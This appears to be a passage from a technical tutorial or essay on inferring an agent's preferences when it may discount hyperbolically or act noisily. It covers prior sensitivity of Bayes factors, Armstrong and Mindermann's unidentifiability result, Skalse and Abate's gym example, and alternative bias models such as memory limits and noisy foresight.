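Utility and noise share a scale, so doubling the range of every utility, including any costs, has the same effect as doubling the range of α. Each agent in the new space behaves like an agent in the old space with the same preferences and twice the α. This makes high noise less probable but doesn't change the share of careful discounters who fit the observed behaviour. The penalty on discounting grows only if one utility's range grows relative to the others, as it did when the procrastinator's reward could go up to 80 while the cost of work stayed at 1.

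Observers can remove the redundancy by fixing one utility as the unit. In the procrastination example, the unit is the effort of working, so a reward of up to 8 is worth at most eight times that effort. With an α of 10, an agent choosing between two options that differ by one unit picks the worse one about once in 22,000 choices. Readers can judge whether these figures are realistic, which they couldn't do while both scales were free.

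Fixing a unit doesn't make the prior neutral, because the prior still depends on which unit the observer chooses. Suppose the reward is worth between one and eight times the effort. If the effort is the unit and the reward is uniform from 1 to 8, the probability that the reward is worth more than four times the effort is 57%. If the reward is the unit and the effort is uniform from 1/8 to 1, that probability is 14%.

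### How much noise to expect

Many researchers avoid a prior on α by giving it a fixed value. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, call it the "rationality coefficient" and report that earlier work often left it out, which amounts to setting it to 1, or used one fixed value for every kind of feedback. A fixed value is still a prior, and it leaves no room for doubt. For the procrastinator, it more or less decides the result:

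| Fixed value of α | Bayes factor for discounting |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | about 2 |
| 10 | about 10,000 |
| 100 | too large to be worth calculating |

At α = 1, the agent waits about half the time whether or not it discounts. At α = 100, an agent that doesn't discount and wants the reward almost never waits. The prior on noise therefore matters far more here than the choice between k, w and log k.

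Ghosal and colleagues tested having the observer estimate α instead of assuming a value. They simulated people giving feedback in small grid worlds, with 1,000 candidate reward functions. In a calibration phase, the observer knew what the simulated person wanted, saw five pieces of feedback for each of four reward functions, and chose the α that best fitted the feedback. The observer then used that α to infer an unknown reward function from five more pieces of feedback. When the feedback was very noisy, estimating α worked far better than assuming α = 1 and almost as well as knowing the true value.

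Ghosal and colleagues also found that overestimating α did more harm than underestimating it. If a person picks an option worse than the best one by g, the likelihood of their true reward is at most e^(−αg). With g = 1, this limit is 0.37 for an observer who assumes α = 1, and 0.00005 for one who assumes α = 10. A single mistake will make the second observer reject the true reward. They therefore advise erring on the low side when estimating α.

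That advice suits an observer who treats every mistake as noise and only wants to know the reward, but not one who is comparing explanations, because a low α makes discounters and non-discounters behave so similarly that the data can hardly distinguish them.

Calibration can also hide a bias. In another test, the simulated people were short-sighted, but the observer still modelled them as noisy. Fitting α generally improved the inferred rewards. In the most short-sighted case that Ghosal and colleagues discuss, the noise model matched the behaviour closely but recovered the reward less well than a correct model of the bias. These simulated people discounted exponentially, but the same could happen with hyperbolic discounting. An observer who calibrates α on an impatient person's choices may mistake the impatience for noise, then use the resulting low α to compare discounting with noise. It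 would be safer to calibrate on choices that involve no delays, or to estimate α and k together.

### Learning the prior from other people

A prior based on evidence of how impatient people are could replace a uniform prior over an arbitrary range. Vieider (2024), in *Bayesian Estimation of Decision Models*, considers it natural to summarise past results as a probability distribution and use that as the prior for the next study. For discounting, researchers would estimate the discount rate k for each participant in an earlier study, fit a bell curve to the values of log k, and use that curve as the prior on log k for a new agent.

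Such a prior could make discounting a less likely explanation of procrastination. Suppose, with invented figures, that the discount rate k has a median of 0.01 per day and that ln k has a standard deviation of 1.5. On the log scale, a rate of 1 is then about three standard deviations above the median, and only about 0.1% of people exceed it. No careful discounter with a rate of 1 or less fits the textbook's data, so discounting would have no real advantage over noise as an explanation. The invented median may not be far off for money, since someone with k = 1 per day would take 100 dollars today over 150 tomorrow, and few people would do that.

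It's less clear that discount rates for money apply to donuts. If one of Alice's steps takes a minute, k = 1 per step is 1,440 per day, and a prior based on choices about money over weeks would almost rule that out. Perhaps Alice isn't a discounter, but temptation at the door of a shop may also differ from impatience about a payment, or one hyperbolic curve may not fit both minutes and months.

Hierarchical models learn the prior from the same population as the agent. The observer watches n agents and assumes that their values of log k follow a bell curve with an unknown mean μ and standard deviation s. Bayes' rule updates both using everyone's behaviour:

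$$P(\mu,s \mid D_1,\dots,D_n) \propto P(\mu,s)\prod_{i=1}^{n}\int P(D_i \mid k)\,P(k \mid \mu,s)\,dk$$

The prior for the next agent is the bell curve averaged over this posterior. Vieider points out that this lets researchers estimate individual parameters from sparse data, because the group estimates act as priors for each individual.

In the five-choice example, the region of parameters where discounting fits the choices held 2% of a uniform prior. If we fitted a hierarchical model and found that 25% of discounters have parameters in that region, the marginal likelihood would be 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.225, and discounting would be favoured over noise by about 7 to 1. If we found that only 0.1% do, noise would be favoured by about 35 to 1. In both cases, the Occam factor would be an estimate of how common such people are among discounters, which is much easier to defend than a share of an arbitrary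 range.

The method assumes that the new agent resembles the others, and it still needs a prior on μ and s. That prior matters little if the observer has watched many agents whose behaviour is informative about k. The observer also has to set the prior on k without using the data that will test discounting. Someone who adjusts the prior to fit Alice's walk and then tests discounting on the same walk can raise the Occam factor to 1, which removes the penalty.

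### Priors from a formula

Harold Jeffreys proposed a rule that gives equivalent priors whichever variable the observer starts from. It makes the prior density proportional to the square root of the Fisher information, which measures how sharply the probabilities of the possible data change as the parameter changes. Switching from k to w changes the Fisher information by exactly the amount needed to keep the two priors consistent.

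For example, suppose an agent can take a small reward now or a larger reward R after a delay d, and let p be the probability that it waits. Differentiating the softmax formula gives

$$\text{prior density of } k \;\propto\; \sqrt{p(1-p)}\;\frac{\alpha R d}{(1+kd)^2}$$

If the agent is very noisy, p stays near 1/2 and the square root hardly varies, so the prior is nearly uniform on the weight 1/(1 + kd). For k between 0 and 4, the probability that k is above 1 is then again 37.5% with a delay of one step, but only 2.4% with a delay of thirty steps.

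Jeffreys's rule settles which variable to use, but it makes the prior depend on the choice the observer is about to offer, even though asking about a month instead of a day doesn't make the agent more patient. Reference priors, which statisticians design so that the observer can expect to learn as much as possible from the data, agree with Jeffreys's rule for a single well-behaved parameter and have the same drawback.

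Both kinds of prior are meant for estimation, where it makes sense to let the data dominate. They are often improper, which leaves the Bayes factor undefined if only one explanation has the parameter. Even when they are proper, they favour parameter values for which the data would be informative, regardless of how common agents with those values are, so an Occam factor based on one of them would be hard to interpret.

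### Seeing what a prior predicts

An observer can simulate agents from any prior and see how they behave. The online tutorial *Analyzing Bayesian cognitive models* uses the diner from earlier, whose expected utility is 2.1 higher for the French restaurant than for the Italian one. It puts a uniform prior from 0 to 5 on α and asks readers, as an exercise, to find what this prior alone predicts.

The diner chooses the French restaurant with probability 1/(1 + e^(−2.1α)), which averages about 93% over the prior. More than half of the simulated diners (56%) choose it over 99% of the time, and only 21% choose it less than 90% of the time. A uniform prior on α is therefore far from uniform over behaviour. It conflicts with the belief that diners often pick the restaurant they like less, and someone who holds that belief can see the conflict before collecting any data.

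The check is even more useful for the procrastinator. Among careful agents, the textbook's 40 pairs of discount rate and reward make these predictions:

| Behaviour | Share of pairs |
| --- | --- |
| Works on the first day | 60% |
| Works between the second day and the eighth | 0% |
| Works at the last chance | 10% |
| Never works | 30% |

Real people do start tasks in the middle of the available time, so the zero shows that the model is missing something. Changing the ranges would not fix this, because careful Naive agents never start in the middle. The model might need to include differences in convenience between days, or Sophisticated planning.

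### Reporting several priors

Since no prior is clearly correct, a researcher can report how the Bayes factor changes across several reasonable ones. Halving and doubling the prior's spread, as Kass and Raftery advise, is a start, but it doesn't test the choice of variable or the link between utility and noise.

It is also useful to change more than one prior assumption at a time. For the procrastinator, a uniform prior on log k with a lower limit of 0.01 reduces the Bayes factor from 140 to about 34, and allowing rewards of up to 80 instead reduces it to about 10. Both results still favour discounting fairly clearly. Together, the two changes reduce the Bayes factor to about 2.5, which is hardly worth mentioning on Kass and Raftery's scale.

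The researcher still has to decide which priors are reasonable. If they allow any prior on the discounters' parameters, the Bayes factor can be anywhere from 0 to about 2,000, depending on how much of the prior lies in the fitting region. Readers could conclude nothing from a range that wide, so the researcher has to justify the limits on the allowed priors with the same kind of argument they would need for a single prior.

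Some methods of calculating the marginal likelihood can exaggerate its sensitivity to the prior's range. Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues (2022) give an example in *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization*. The parameter affects the data only through its sine, so a wider range includes more regions that fit the data, and the true marginal likelihood stays roughly constant. The common Laplace approximation fits a bell curve to only one peak, so its estimate falls steadily as the range widens.

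### Should the marginal likelihood decide at all?

Some statisticians prefer not to use the marginal likelihood to choose between models. Lotfi and colleagues count Andrew Gelman and his co-authors among these critics, whose objections include its sensitivity to prior assumptions and its failure with improper priors. Sensitivity is a particular worry here because, as we saw earlier, sensible estimates within each explanation don't show that the comparison between them is sound.

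Lotfi and colleagues have a different objection. The marginal likelihood is the probability that the prior would have generated the data, but people often want to know how well a model will predict new data once it has learned from the old. The two can rank models differently. A model with a vague prior may predict the first few observations badly, which lowers its marginal likelihood, but then learn quickly and predict everything afterwards better than its rival.

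The probability of a sequence of choices is a product of one-step predictions, each of which uses everything observed so far:

$$P(D \mid M) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(D_i \mid D_1,\dots,D_{i-1}, M)$$

Lotfi and colleagues propose dropping the early factors and keeping the later ones. They call the result the conditional marginal likelihood. In their experiments with neural networks, it predicted performance on new data better than the full product did. It is similar to the common practice of scoring a model on held-out data, which is data not used to fit the model.

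Held-out scoring sounds like a cure for arbitrary ranges, since the early predictions are the ones that depend most obviously on the prior. The procrastinator shows that it may not be. Suppose the observer learns from the eight waits and scores only the prediction for the last day:

| Range of rewards | Bayes factor from the eight waits | Bayes factor from the last day | Both together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
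| Up to 8 | 3.4 | 41 | 140 |
| Up to 80 | 3.2 | 3.1 | 10 |

Almost all of the sensitivity is in the part that the observer kept. With rewards up to 8, an observer who rules out discounting gives the work on the last day a probability of only about 0.6%. With rewards up to 80, few undiscounted agents are indifferent to the reward, so noise is a more credible reason for the waiting, and the probability rises to about 7%. Eight identical waits aren't enough to remove the prior's influence. If the agent did the whole task again and the observer scored only the second attempt, the odds would favour discounting by several hundred to one with either range.

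Lotfi and colleagues object to marginal likelihoods only for some purposes. They think that marginal likelihoods work well for testing fixed hypotheses, and they don't regard sensitivity to the prior as a fault. In their example, general relativity beats its rivals at explaining Mercury's orbit because it could hardly have fitted any other orbit. Testing whether Alice gave in to temptation is less straightforward, although it looks like the same kind of question. General relativity made a definite prediction, whereas people rarely believe that utilities are uniform from 0 to 10. A marginal likelihood tests temptation together with that assumption, so the result is interesting only to the extent that the assumption is credible.

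A defender can add that the full product is already a predictive score, and that dropping its early factors discards evidence, as training the prior on the first walk did. The observer also has to decide how many factors to drop, and a single short walk may leave nothing to score.

Held-out scores are also poor at detecting the absence of a bias. Suppose an agent doesn't discount at all. After enough choices, the posterior of a model that lets k vary will concentrate near 0. Its predictions will then almost match those of a model that fixes k at 0, so the two will score nearly the same on later choices, however long the observer watches. The marginal likelihood still penalises the first model for the prior probability it gave to discount rates that fit the choices poorly, so it can favour the conclusion that the agent doesn't discount.

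## Can more behaviour settle the matter, whatever the prior?

An observer who can't justify a prior might hope to make it irrelevant by watching for longer. Three episodes left the model of Evans and colleagues only 59% confident that the agent preferred the cafe, but three episodes is very little behaviour. The logarithm of the posterior odds after n episodes shows what more of it would do:

$$\ln(\text{posterior odds}) = \ln(\text{prior odds}) + \sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln\frac{P(D_i\mid D_1,\dots,D_{i-1},M_1)}{P(D_i\mid D_1,\dots,D_{i-1},M_2)}$$

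Each episode adds a term to the sum, while the prior odds stay fixed. If M₁ keeps predicting better on average, the sum grows in proportion to n and eventually outweighs any finite prior odds, which statisticians describe as the prior "washing out".

In the five-choice example, n identical walks favour discounting over noise by 0.02 × 28.8ⁿ to 1. An observer who began a million to one against discounting would favour it after the sixth walk. Six walks would still be just enough if one parameter's range were ten times as wide, because the Occam penalty applies only once.

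More behaviour can settle the matter only if the explanations predict different behaviour, the true one has a prior above zero, and the observer keeps seeing situations in which the predictions differ. A positive prior on discounting isn't enough if it leaves out the true discount rate k. An observer who allows no rate above 1 will never conclude that k is 4, however long the agent procrastinates.

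Even then, evidence for discounting builds up much faster than evidence against it. If an agent discounts, the odds in favour of discounting grow exponentially with the number of informative choices, but if it doesn't, the odds in favour of no discounting grow only with the square root of that number. This is because a model that lets k vary includes rates so close to 0 that they predict the choices almost as well as k = 0 does. If 100 choices gave odds of 10 to 1 that an agent doesn't discount, reaching 100 to 1 would take about 10,000 choices.

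### Explanations that predict the same behaviour

If two explanations give every sequence of actions the same probability, each new term in the sum is zero and the odds never change. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show how general this problem is. They model a person as a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns any reward function into a policy. They also assume the observer already knows the person's whole policy, so further observation could not help.

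Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The proof takes one line, because a planner can ignore what the person wants and always produce the observed policy. For example, three different explanations fit Alice's walk perfectly. She might want nothing and have a planner that takes this walk regardless. She might want exactly what she does, with a reward of 1 for every step she takes and 0 for any other. Or she might hate every step and have a planner that always picks the worst action.

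A prior favouring simplicity doesn't rule out these silly explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Any explanation that fits can be run to produce the policy, so describing the policy takes hardly more code than the simplest explanation does. A silly explanation needs only the policy and a few more lines, so it is always close to the shortest possible. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward function also adds almost nothing to the length, so a simplicity prior can't distinguish Alice from someone with exactly the opposite preferences who always acts against them.

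They also conjecture that any explanation we would find reasonable is much longer than the silly ones. It would have to specify, for example, why an irrelevant number seems to sway what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. If a reasonable explanation took 20 more bits to describe than a silly one, a prior that halves with every bit would put it at a disadvantage of about a million to one, and no behaviour could reduce that. They describe the arguments for this conjecture as mostly qualitative.

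The follow-up blog post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* compares the situation with two physical theories that make identical predictions. Physicists can use either theory without caring which is true, but someone who wants to help Alice does have to care, because the best way to help her depends on what she wants.

One reply is that program length depends on the programming language, and in some contrived language the true explanation is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, but an observer would have to know the true explanation already to choose that language. Another reply treats biases as sensible ways of using limited computing power, which would give the observer a prior over planners. Armstrong and Mindermann think this would be extremely difficult in practice, and object that it assumes people have roughly the same goals as evolution.

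Armstrong and Mindermann favour adding what they call normative assumptions. People often agree about when someone else is being irrational, so they must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and don't come from observation alone. The restaurant model also makes such assumptions. It attaches utilities to restaurants instead of individual steps, and it allows only three types of planner, each with softmax noise. These restrictions exclude all three silly explanations before the observer sees what Alice does. An observer using the model can therefore separate discounting from noise despite the theorem, but only because of restrictions that didn't come from Alice's behaviour.

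### What stays hidden when the bias is known

Skalse and Abate show that unlimited data can leave some of an agent's preferences hidden even when its discounting, noise and type are all known. Softmax choices depend only on differences in value between actions, so a Naive agent behaves identically under two reward functions that give it the same differences at every state. They say that two such functions differ by "naive potential shaping". They prove that a Naive agent's behaviour identifies its reward function up to naive potential shaping and no further, and they prove a matching result for Sophisticated agents.

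This matters if the observer wants to use the inferred rewards to work out how the agent should act with a different discount function. Another of their theorems covers any environment with a fixed maximum length in which the agent has at least some control over where it goes. In such an environment, every reward function has an alternative that produces the same observed behaviour but different behaviour under the new discounting, unless a one-step delay reduces a reward's value by the same proportion under both discount functions. In particular, the observer can't be sure what a hyperbolic discounter would do without its bias.

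Skalse and Abate's gym example can show how this happens. Agent A has the rewards they use, and Agent B is an invented alternative. Both are Naive, with k = 1, and going home is worth 0.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Buying the membership | −1 | 1 |
| Exercising | −16 | −1 |
| Benefits a step later | 30 | 0 |
| Advantage of buying over going home, seen from the start | 1 | 1 |
| Advantage of exercising over going home, once a member | −1 | −1 |
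| Best plan without discounting | buy and exercise | buy and go home |

Agent A wants to be fit but keeps putting off exercise. Agent B likes owning a gym membership, mildly dislikes exercise and gets no benefit from it. At any noise level, the two buy memberships at the same rate and exercise at the same rate, so an observer could watch one of them for years without learning whether it was A or B. But a friend who wanted to help should encourage only A to exercise.

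One extra fact can break the tie. Knowing that buying the membership is worth −1 rules out B, and the differences in the table then leave −16 and 30 as the only possible values for exercise and its benefits. The textbook's observer similarly knew that working had a utility of −1 for the procrastinator.

If the discount rate is also unknown, the ambiguity returns. An agent with k = 2, for whom exercise is worth −9.75 and the benefits 26.25, behaves exactly like Agent A in this gym. In another gym, where the benefits take one step longer to arrive, the two would behave differently because, after buying, exercising would be worth −6 to Agent A and −4.5 to the other agent. Observing an agent in a new situation can therefore help even when more observations of the old one would not. The theorem concerns a single environment and puts no limits on the rewards, so it describes a worst case. Armstrong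 and Mindermann's problem is harder to escape because, without restrictions on the planner, it remains no matter how many environments are observed.

### When the true explanation isn't on the list

If the observer has left out the true explanation, the posterior still settles down. It concentrates on the settings whose predictions come closest to the agent's real behaviour. Let q(D) be the probability that the agent really produces behaviour D in an episode. The measure of distance is

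$$K(\theta)=\sum_D q(D)\,\ln\frac{q(D)}{P(D\mid\theta)}$$

which statisticians call the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is the average amount by which θ falls short of the truth in log probability, per episode, and the posterior ends up on the θ for which K is smallest. Bayes' rule compares explanations only with one another, so the observer can become practically certain of the best one on the list even if it is a poor one.

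The person from earlier waits for a convenient day or, if none comes, the last chance. Suppose this person doesn't discount, four days in five are inconvenient, and the observer uses the textbook's grid for the procrastinator, which doesn't include waiting for a convenient day as an explanation.

One agent on the grid, a Naive discounter with k = 4, R = 7 and α = 10, closely imitates this person. Its probability of waiting rises from 80% on the first day to 90% on the eighth, and it works at the last chance 92% of the time. No undiscounted agent on the grid both waits nearly as often and reliably finishes. By a rough calculation, each new task on average more than doubles the odds in favour of discounting, so after twenty tasks they would typically exceed a million to one, even though this person has no bias.

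The observer could simulate the winning agent and compare it with the person, but the two behave so similarly that it would take around sixty tasks to get odds of 20 to 1 against the winning agent. Adding "waits for a convenient day" to the list of explanations would fix the problem, but the observer would have to think of it first.

An observer who assumes the wrong bias can also misjudge what the person wants. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) describes a student who starts writing a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline. Psychologists call this underestimate the planning fallacy. An observer who tries to explain the missed deadline by hyperbolic discounting might infer that the student enjoys long nights of writing.

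### Learning the bias instead of assuming it

Shah and colleagues tested whether an observer could train a neural network to imitate a person's planning instead of choosing a list of biases. They simulated twelve demonstrators on small grids with seven rewarded squares. One planned perfectly, two discounted as Naive and Sophisticated agents, one looked only a short way ahead, and two were over- and underconfident about where their moves would take them. The other six were noisy versions of these. Shah and colleagues then calculated how much of the maximum true reward someone would get by planning perfectly for the rewards the observer inferred.

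| The observer's assumption about planning | Average share of the maximum reward |
| --- | --- |
| The demonstrator plans perfectly | 67.0% |
| The demonstrator has softmax noise | 79.7% |
| Learned from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learned along with the rewards, starting from perfect planning | 86.4% |
| Learned along with the rewards, with no such start | 2.6% |

Learning the bias worked better on average than assuming either of the two standard models. But the last row seems to show Armstrong and Mindermann's problem in practice. The inferred rewards were almost worthless when the observer had to learn the planner and the rewards together, with nothing to suggest that the demonstrator was good at getting what it wanted.

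The two successful methods avoided this by making their own assumptions. Both assumed that the demonstrator plans the same way across similar tasks. Shah and colleagues call this a strong assumption because people may well have different biases in different tasks. One method also assumed that the demonstrator is close to optimal, and the other that the observer knows what the demonstrator wants in some of the tasks.

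The neural network also planned imprecisely. For a demonstrator with no bias, an exact planning algorithm scored 98.1%, while the network that learned from known rewards scored 86.9%. The exact algorithm even did better for the noiseless Naive discounter, with 96.1% against 91.1%, although it didn't model discounting. But it averaged only 71.9% over all twelve demonstrators, presumably because it did badly with the noisy ones. In these grids, a mistake about noise seems to have lowered scores more than a mistake about discounting. Shah and colleagues suggest that some biases do little harm because, if the demonstrator eventually reaches the best square, an observer who assumes perfect planning can still tell which square that is.

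### Specific limits instead of random error

Other researchers keep the list of explanations short but replace random error with a specific limit on people's thinking. Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, model people who stop planning after a certain amount of computation, and infer that amount along with their goals. In their example, an agent in a maze prefers an orange star to a blue one, but goes to the blue star when the route to the orange one is hard to find. If the best routes are equally long in an easy maze and a hard one, softmax predicts the same choices in both, because its predictions depend only on the options' values, not on how hard those values are to work out.

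Jacob and colleagues first simulated agents that searched mazes to five different depths. Their model predicted 44% of the agents' moves in new positions, compared with 20% for softmax. The comparison favoured their model because they had used it to generate the data. The fitted softmax noise did not differ significantly between the agents, even though some looked one step ahead and others twenty.

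With human data, the advantage nearly disappeared. With chess players grouped by rating, their model predicted 44.17% of moves correctly, and a rival that fitted a different setting of the search predicted 43.77%. In a game where people described colours to a partner, their model scored 84.0% against 83.9% for softmax when players were grouped by skill, and 82.7% against 83.5% when rounds were grouped by difficulty. The inferred budgets were still informative, because they rose with a chess player's rating and with the time available for each move. Two models can therefore predict behaviour almost equally well but explain people's mistakes differently, which makes it difficult to choose between them by comparing their predictions.

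In *More Than Irrational*, Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025) replace noise with forgetting. A simulated agent has to look at an object in one room, remember it, and walk to whichever end of a corridor has the same object. At each step, it loses each of its memories of the object with probability θ. With θ = 0.4, the agent looks at the object several times before leaving. With θ = 0.7, it sometimes turns back to check, and with θ = 1 it guesses without looking. A softmax observer might mistake the extra looks and the turning back for random errors, although they are sensible for an agent that forgets.

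The observer started with a uniform prior on eleven values of θ. Its average error fell by 90% within 45 steps and by 95% within 78, and ended below 0.01. In one run with θ = 0.4, the posterior first narrowed to 0.4 and 0.6, which lead to similar behaviour, before settling on 0.4. The evidence quickly outweighed the uniform prior, but Zhu and colleagues had arranged ideal conditions. The observer knew the maze and exactly how memories fade, and the true θ was on its list. They acknowledge that their model of memory is probably too simple for realistic agents, so the list used by an observer of real people could again omit the true explanation.

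### Situations that separate discounting from noise

Even if the observer considers the right explanations, more behaviour may not distinguish between them if it comes from the wrong situations. Watching the same task repeatedly soon makes random error a less likely explanation. But if the procrastinator never makes mistakes, a hundred repetitions leave the observer with the same four pairs of discount rate and reward as the first, with the same relative probabilities.

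Changing the delay is more useful. Suppose an agent with α = 0.1 chooses between 100 dollars and 110 dollars a day later, and values each dollar at 1:

| Discount rate | Takes the 110 when the 100 is due today | Takes the 110 when the 100 is due in thirty days |
| --- | --- | --- |
| k = 0 | 73% | 73% |
| k = 1 | 1% | 51% |

An undiscounted agent makes the same proportion of errors however distant the payments are, whereas the discounter's choices change as the payments approach. To tell the two apart, the observer needs to see choices between near payments as well as distant ones. Discounting shrinks the values of distant payments and so the gap between them, which makes the discounter's choices look almost random. An observer who offered only distant payments might conclude that this agent was very noisy.

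### Choices that bind the agent's future self

Someone who expects to be tempted may want to remove the temptation in advance. If Skalse and Abate's gym offered a contract that forced members to exercise, a Sophisticated agent would pay up to 1 for it, because it would otherwise go home, and at the start it values buying a membership and exercising at 1. A Naive agent would see no reason to pay, because it already expects to exercise. Turning down the contract is therefore evidence against Sophistication, but only weak evidence about discounting in general.

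Accepting the contract looks like strong evidence against noise, but there is a complication. Agents in the restaurant model foresee their own random errors, so a noisy agent might also like to have a bad option removed. Suppose the agent doesn't discount and will later choose between two options whose utilities differ by g. It will pick the worse one with probability 1/(1 + e^(αg)), so removing that option is worth

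$$\frac{g}{1+e^{\alpha g}}$$

The agent's decision whether to remove the option is also noisy, and the probability that it does so depends on α times this gain. With x = αg, that product is x/(1 + eˣ), which is never more than 0.28. Even if removing the option carries no penalty, the agent therefore removes it at most 57% of the time, because the noise that makes removal useful also makes the agent less reliable at choosing it.

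A Sophisticated agent with α = 10 would accept a free gym contract almost every time. Each acceptance therefore favours this agent over undiscounted softmax noise by at least about 1.75 to 1, and ten acceptances in a row by more than 250 to 1. A ratio that large would settle most disagreements about priors, provided the agent had no other reason to sign, such as pleasing a friend.

### How long the choice takes

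Softmax is only one form that noise can take. In *Time Will Tell*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018) point out that an observer can infer nothing about preferences from choices without assuming something about the noise. Suppose that when Alice reaches the corner, she prefers the donut by 1 on 60% of her walks and the cafe by 2 on the other 40%. She values the cafe more on average, by 0.2, but usually eats the donut. Softmax rules this out, because it always makes the option with the higher average value the more frequent choice.

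Response times can reveal what has happened, because people tend to decide faster when one option seems much better than the other. Let p be the probability that Alice chooses the donut, and let F(t) be the share of her choices of an option that she makes within time t. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that she values the donut at least as much as the cafe, whatever the shape of the noise, if

$$(1-p)\,F_{\text{cafe}}(t)\;\le\;p\,F_{\text{donut}}(t)\quad\text{for all } t$$

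The condition requires Alice to choose the donut at least as often as the cafe within any time limit the observer picks. In the example, she makes her cafe choices faster because they involve the larger gap. With a short enough limit, she chooses the cafe more often, so the condition fails and the observer can't conclude that she prefers donuts.

The theorem is about noise in a choice between two options and doesn't test for discounting, but an observer could apply it twice. If response times showed that Alice preferred the cafe when she chose in advance and the donut when she chose at the corner, no noise around a fixed preference could explain both results. The observer would need many timed choices in each position, all of them real decisions rather than habits. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues cite evidence that response times follow this pattern in choices between earlier and later rewards.

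### When noise looks like discounting

So far, noise has meant errors in acting on a known value. In *Myopia and Discounting* (2017), Gabaix and Laibson put the noise in foresight instead, and the resulting behaviour looks just like hyperbolic discounting. Their agent is perfectly patient but doesn't know exactly how much a future reward will be worth. When it imagines the reward, its estimate equals the true value u plus a random error, whose variance grows by σ_ε² with each unit of delay. Its prior for rewards of this kind has mean μ and variance σ_u².

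Bayes' rule tells the agent to trust its estimate less when the error is likely to be large. For a reward at delay d, its expectation averages

$$\mu + \frac{1}{1+kd}\,(u-\mu), \qquad k=\frac{\sigma_\varepsilon^2}{\sigma_u^2}$$

If μ is 0, this is u divided by 1 + kd, the hyperbolic formula. Here k is the ratio of the noise in the agent's foresight to the real variation between rewards, rather than a measure of impatience.

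One of their examples is a driver who sees a pothole in the distance. Hitting a pothole usually has a utility of −1, so μ is −1. Hitting this one would have a utility of −4, and swerving would have a utility of −2. Her view is so poor that the variance of her error is nine times that of the prior, and on average she expects hitting the pothole to have a utility of −1.3. That is better than −2, so she drives straight on. An observer might think that she doesn't care about future damage, when in fact she can't see it clearly.

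This agent's preferences also reverse. When both rewards are far off, it tends to prefer the larger, later one. When the smaller reward is immediate, the agent knows its value exactly but still discounts the later one, whose value remains uncertain. Gabaix and Laibson argue that the agent doesn't want to restrict its future choices, because the reversal comes from better information and not from a lack of self-control. If anything, it should want to keep its options open, since it will know more later.

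A taste for commitment would therefore still distinguish a Sophisticated discounter from an agent with noisy foresight. It wouldn't distinguish a Naive discounter from such an agent, since neither wants to commit. But Gabaix and Laibson's model predicts that people will seem less impatient when they have more experience with the kind of choice they face or more time to think about it, and more impatient when they are distracted. A fixed discount rate would produce none of these changes. Gabaix and Laibson cite an experiment in which monkeys seemed to discount rewards by 10% per second in an abstract task on a screen, but discounted very little in a foraging task with the same timing.

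A reward worth less than the prior mean provides another test. If rewards of some kind are worth 1 on average and this one is worth 0.5, an agent with noisy foresight overvalues it when it is delayed. With k = 0.1, the agent's estimate averages 0.75 at a delay of ten steps. A hyperbolic discounter never values a positive reward more when the delay is longer.

To use these tests, the observer has to vary the agent's experience or thinking time, or know what the agent expects from rewards of a given kind. Someone who can only watch Alice walk to lunch can't do any of this. More walks could show that her choices depend on how close the donuts are, but the odds between impatience and poor foresight might always stay close to the prior odds.
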